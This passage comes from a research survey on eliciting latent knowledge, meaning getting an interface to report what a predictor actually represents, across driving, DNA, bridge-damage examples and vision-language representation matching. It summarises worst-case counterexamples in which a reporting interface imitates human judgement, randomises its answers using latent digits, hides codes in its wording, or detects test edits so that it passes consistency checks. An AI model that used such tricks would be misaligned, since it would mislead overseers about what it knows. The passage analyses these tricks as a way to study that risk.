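A recorded path can show that the statement "I am turning left" is false, but not why the car turned. This problem arises in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), which builds training data from recorded drives. A program extracts the manoeuvre from the recording, but the same motion can have different causes, so vision-language models again act as describers and propose reasons from the scene.

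Testing whether a driving model's stated reason affected its decision requires changing the supposed cause. Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always follow the manoeuvre that the reasoning described. If erasing the truck leaves the path unchanged, the truck probably wasn't needed for the decision.

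DNA offers even better checks, because a laboratory can measure what a sequence does, change one letter and measure again. Cell types are weaker evidence because experts usually assign them from the same gene activity that the model receives, which makes the label closer to a description than to an outcome. Switching off a gene and measuring how the cell responds is a more independent test. In every field, the accompanying text also must not reveal the outcome, as it does in the KEGG questions.

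Laboratory results show whether a report is true, but the predictor's output is a better standard for judging whether the report reflects the predictor's own prediction. Evo 2 assigns probabilities to DNA sequences, so researchers could check whether an interface labels a mutation harmful more often when Evo 2 gives the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the normal one. As with the clips in the audit, the most informative mutations would be those where Evo 2's probabilities conflict with laboratory results.

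## Questions that no human can label

A laboratory can measure what a mutation does, but some questions have no such check. Suppose a predictor trained on video of bridges represents hidden damage, which it infers from slight changes in how a bridge vibrates. Engineers can label bridges with obvious cracks and bridges they know to be sound, but not damage that no inspection finds. On every example they can label, a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, gives the same answer as a human simulator, which reports what an engineer would conclude. Whether the interface reports hidden damage therefore depends on how it generalizes from the labelled examples.

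### The hope that a simple interface carries over

The usual hope rests on four premises:

1. For some questions, people's labels are reliable.
2. The predictor represents the answers in the same form whether or not people can check them, so one rule can read off both.
3. That rule is simpler than any other rule that fits the labels.
4. Training finds the simplest rule that fits.

The first premise is often true. The other three can fail even for a linear probe, which is too simple to simulate an engineer. Suppose the latent state contains z₁, which is 1 if a bridge is damaged, and z₂, which is 2 if it has visible cracks, and each is 0 otherwise. In the labelled videos damage and cracks always occur together, so the states are (1, 2) and (0, 0), and any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the labels perfectly. Penalising the sum of squared weights, a common way to keep a probe simple, selects w₁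 = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A bridge with hidden damage has the state (1, 0), so the probe outputs 0.2, much closer to "sound" (0) than to "damaged" (1). If the predictor had encoded damage twice as strongly as cracks, the output would have been 0.8. The simplest probe relies more on whichever property the predictor encodes more strongly, which may be the visible one.

For more powerful interfaces, Christiano and colleagues do give a reason to expect the translator to be simpler. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. They consider several penalties that might push training towards the translator, and describe a case that defeats each one:

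| Training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a model of a person | In a very large predictor, locating human concepts may take more than modelling a person |
| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Working out what a person would think may still be cheaper |
| Reliance on late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video, the translator only the events behind it | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
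| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | The interface can check which predictor it is attached to and answer nonsense for the others |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator's answer changes when tampering becomes visible, even if little else does | A simulator may learn to be consistent in every way people check |

The failure in the first row occurs because the translator can become more complex as the predictor gets larger, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the person. The translator's complexity has no obvious upper limit. If a predictor works with atoms or fields instead of solid objects, even "how many people are in the room?" may need a long definition.

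Interfaces built on language models probably make this worse. A language model has already learned from human text what people tend to say, so it needs little extra to simulate a person. A penalty on the adapter's weights doesn't affect that knowledge.

### A simulator that reasons as well as it can

The hardest simulator to rule out uses its computation to make the best inference human knowledge allows. It would fit every label people can produce, as would an imitation of an onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses in the vault. But the simulator would miss damage that shows only in a pattern no engineer has described.

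One reply is to give the engineers AI assistants that do science and explain their findings. Christiano and colleagues object that training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more resources to train. At any given budget, the predictor may therefore represent things that the assistants can't explain.

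Another reply is to collect labels from a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that the interface extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions to this problem, notes that the interface may instead learn to imitate a judge slightly more careful than the last one, and some hidden damage could still fool that judge.

The most promising reply relies on the limits of computation. No simulator can make every inference that the evidence allows. For example, it can't decrypt a message without the key. The predictor has already done much of the inference, and a translator can reuse it, so under a strict limit on computation the translator might be faster or more accurate than the simulator. This helps only if the training data includes correctly labelled problems that the predictor solves and the simulator can't solve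 within that limit. The encrypted message wouldn't qualify, because the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues think this approach offers much more hope than penalising complexity, but leave open whether someone can build such a dataset.

### The latent state as a random seed

It also seems sensible for training to reward answers that change with the latent state. If only one of two bridges is damaged, their videos may look the same to an engineer even though the predictor's latent states differ. A simulator would then give the same answer for both videos, while a translator would give different answers.

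The *ELK prize results* describes an interface that defeats this reward. Suppose an engineer would put the chance of hidden damage at 5 percent for each of 100 similar-looking bridges, and 5 are damaged. The interface can use the digits of the latent state as random numbers and answer "damaged" for about 5 bridges in 100. Its answers then vary as much as the translator's, and each is plausible to the engineer. But it would find an average of only 0.25 of the 5 damaged bridges, while a translator would find all 5 if the predictor represents the damage correctly. This interface would also pass the test of swapping latent states, since its answers would change with the swap.

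A better reward would measure how useful the answers are, for example by how much they help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use in this way. But the interface could hide a code in its choice of words. If training allows only short, consistent answers, it could instead hide the code in its answers about facts that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon (the Alignment Research Center's example). The Center considers this second trick a substantial extra assumption, because such a code may be too hard to compute, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of assumption could defeat. Its contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but the results include a counterexample to every main type of proposal.

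The counterexamples are worst cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces interfaces like these. The random-seed trick gives an advantage only if training rewards variable answers, which training on captions and questions doesn't do. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works in every case.

### Labels set by construction

Labels set by construction, like the playback speeds that V-JEPA-LM learned, can mark differences too small for people to perceive. For example, a program could speed up a clip by 2 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. To measure how well training carries over to such differences, researchers could train the interface only on speed differences that people can see, then test it on smaller ones. If its answers stay correct down to the smallest difference that a probe can read, it is not imitating human perception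 of speed, but if they fail where people fail, it may be. The test still requires someone to know what speed is and how to change it.

Engineers could get labels for hidden damage by weakening test bridges or simulating them. The Alignment Research Center is concerned that a wide range of realistic simulations is very hard to build, so a predictor trained only on them will probably be worse than one trained on real data. It is also concerned that if the predictor learns from both, the interface may translate correctly for simulated scenes and do something else for real ones. Using a learned model as the simulator brings back the original problem, because someone then has to find out what that model represents.

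Simulation also can't provide labels for a kind of damage that nobody has thought of, because the programmer would have to include its causes without knowing about them and then recognise the result.

### Do images and text share a geometry?

If predictors and language models arranged their concepts in the same way, people might be able to match the two arrangements without labelling anything. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

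Their mathematical argument assumes that every event produces exactly one image and one text, and that each of these identifies the event. A contrastive learner that treats observations close together in time as matching pairs then ends up with embeddings f for which

f(xₐ) · f(x_b) = log [ P(zₐ | z_b) / P(zₐ) ] + constant

where zₐ and z_b are the events behind the observations xₐ and x_b, and P(zₐ | z_b) is the probability of zₐ occurring near z_b. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so a model of images and a model of texts get the same dot products. Embeddings with the same dot products have the same geometry and differ at most by a rotation or reflection.

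Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. A photograph contains details that its caption leaves out, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. This limit is serious here because the hidden damage is recorded in the video but not in any text.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured agreement between vision and language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each item, it compared the 10 nearest images according to a vision model with the 10 nearest captions according to a language model, and calculated the fraction of items the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

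Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more images. With 15 million images, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models pick another car as the nearest neighbour of a car because no other image is closer. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so models of each kind share a fine structure of their own. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

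Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling which image goes with which text and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours survived. "Near" is still coarse in that test, since 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about one percent of the collection, so the result does not necessarily contradict Koepke and colleagues, who found agreement only in coarse structure.

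### A theorem and its gap

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a version of the hypothesis for the family of models that V-JEPA belongs to. Each model learns from pairs of observations and minimises

E‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

where z and z′ are the states of the world behind the two observations and h is the embedding. The embedding's coordinates must have an average of zero and a variance of one, and be uncorrelated, so the model can't return a constant. If models of images and of text learn from pairs that relate the same states, and this problem has only one solution up to rotation, their embeddings agree up to rotation. Balestriero and LeCun also trained a text model with 109 million parameters on pairs of captions for the same image. Its agreement with DINOv2 on the 1,024 images was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a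 language model with 72 billion parameters.

The condition about a single solution matters because it fails when both members of a pair always show the same state, which is how the proof's introduction describes its pairs. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) shows that z = z′ in this case, so the loss is 0 for every permitted h. With 60 possible states and embeddings of 8 numbers, two models could both reach zero loss and have nothing in common. The theorem is sound, but it is vacuous unless some pairs link different states.

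It also doesn't cover V-JEPA. Balestriero and LeCun compare the two embeddings directly, while V-JEPA uses a second network to predict one from the other. V-JEPA's pairs are also parts of one clip, so they share details such as lighting and viewpoint that text wouldn't mention. In the theory, models trained on such pairs can use part of their embedding for those details and agree less well with text.

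### Matching without pairs

Coarse agreement is enough for some matching. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, showed that it is sometimes possible to match vision and language embeddings without being told any of the matches. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended this to collections of separate images and captions. Their method groups each collection into 30 clusters and pairs up the clusters whose positions relative to one another are most alike. From that starting point it looks for a rotation W and a matching π that maximise

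Σᵢ (W xᵢ) · y_π(i)

where xᵢ is an image embedding and y_π(i) the embedding of the text assigned to it. It alternates between improving the matching and improving the rotation.

The error is the share of candidates that rank above the true match, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect result. The method's average error was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP. It usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. It sorted CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes with 47.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent.

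Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the matching much more reliable by combining seven vision encoders into one space and three text encoders into another before looking for the rotation. The table compares this with rotations fitted on known pairs:

| Error | Without pairs | With known pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and captions | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.002 | 0.002 |
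| Radiology images and text | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and text | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The method does no better than guessing for radiology and molecules, which are among the fields where people would most like to learn something from a model. Fairly good rotations exist for both, but searching longer wouldn't find them, because the quantity the method maximises is higher for the wrong rotations than for those fitted on true pairs. Yin and colleagues can detect both failures by checking whether other pairs of encoders support the same matches. But a cutoff that worked on everyday photographs rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another collection, so it is hard to know how much agreement to require in a new field.

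Matching by geometry has an advantage over training on labels for shared concepts, because there are no labelling mistakes to copy, but it helps much less with hidden damage. Telling a sound bridge from one that only looks sound requires a fine distinction within a category, which is where the representations of vision and language models are least alike. The positions of the sentences also depend on what people have written. If nobody has described the vibration pattern, there is no sentence in the right place, and the nearest one will be about something else.

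### More than one translation fits

Balestriero and LeCun show that, in their setting, k known pairs in general position are enough to determine the rotation when each embedding has k numbers, and the same rotation then applies to every other input. The hope is that people can match a few hundred things they can check, then use the rotation to translate the rest.

But the pairs have to vary in every direction. Li works out what happens if they span only r of the k directions. The rotation then remains undetermined in the others, with

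(k − r)(k − r − 1) / 2

free parameters. With 768 numbers and pairs that span 760 directions, 28 parameters remain free. If the predictor represents hidden damage in one of the 8 missing directions, every one of those rotations fits the known pairs and they translate the damage differently.

A more flexible interface can fit more ways of assigning words to the model's states. A linear probe on 1,024 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labels on 1,025 clips, unless the clips' states all lie in one hyperplane. It would fit just as well if the labels called the sound bridges "damaged" and the damaged ones "sound", or if they were assigned at random. Correct training answers are therefore weak evidence that "damaged" refers to whatever the predictor represents as damage, and an interface may faithfully report the results of a wrong translation.

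More labels rule out accidental translations, but some wrong translations agree with every label people can give. A latent feature that responds both to undamaged bridges and to bridges with hidden damage could mean "undamaged" or "undamaged, or damaged in a way nobody can see". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation is about.

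Testing how a feature affects the predictor's output can narrow the choice. If a feature means "damaged", strengthening it should increase how far the predictor forecasts the bridge will sag under a heavy lorry. One contest proposal would make such an edit by finding the smallest change to the latent state that switches the interface's answer to "damaged". It would then run the predictor from the edited state and check whether the interface's other answers still make sense.

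The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an interface that checks one part of the latent state for signs of editing. When it finds an edit, it treats it as a coded instruction and answers as a person would if told that the bridge was damaged. Its answers are then consistent with each other, although none of them comes from the predictor's representation of the bridge. This works because the interface helps determine the edit. Taking the edit from the predictor's own states, as in the proposed test with the hidden ball, avoids this problem but requires test bridges whose condition somebody knows.

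### Concepts without words

Some of a model's concepts may have no translation because people don't have them. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society using principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to what individual people believe. They worry most about messier cases, in which the model's way of dividing up the world isn't recognisable as a set of concepts. For a question in ordinary words, predicting what a person would say might then be easier for an interface than translating what the model knows.

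In 2025 Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining new words for concepts that models have and people lack. For the bridge predictor, researchers could pick a feature of the latent state, call it "dravic", and show engineers many videos in which it is strong or weak. The engineers have learned the word if they can predict the feature's strength in new videos.

The latent state determines whether "dravic" applies, so there is no established human answer for the interface to imitate. But the method works only if people can learn to detect the feature, which may be as hard as identifying a patient's race from an X-ray. If examples don't help, people would have to learn the word through the feature's consequences, such as "dravic bridges need repair sooner", which is how they learned to talk about electrons. Someone must be able to observe those consequences, but not every video needs a label.

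People may also be unable to answer the old questions in a new vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "bridge" or "damage", so people could use it to predict every video and still not know how to answer their original question. Christiano and colleagues hope that the right correspondence would be obvious once someone found it. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation we live in, along with a program that displays it as video. Finding ourselves in the code could be much quicker than discovering its laws. They aren't satisfied with this hope, because they want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might be given.
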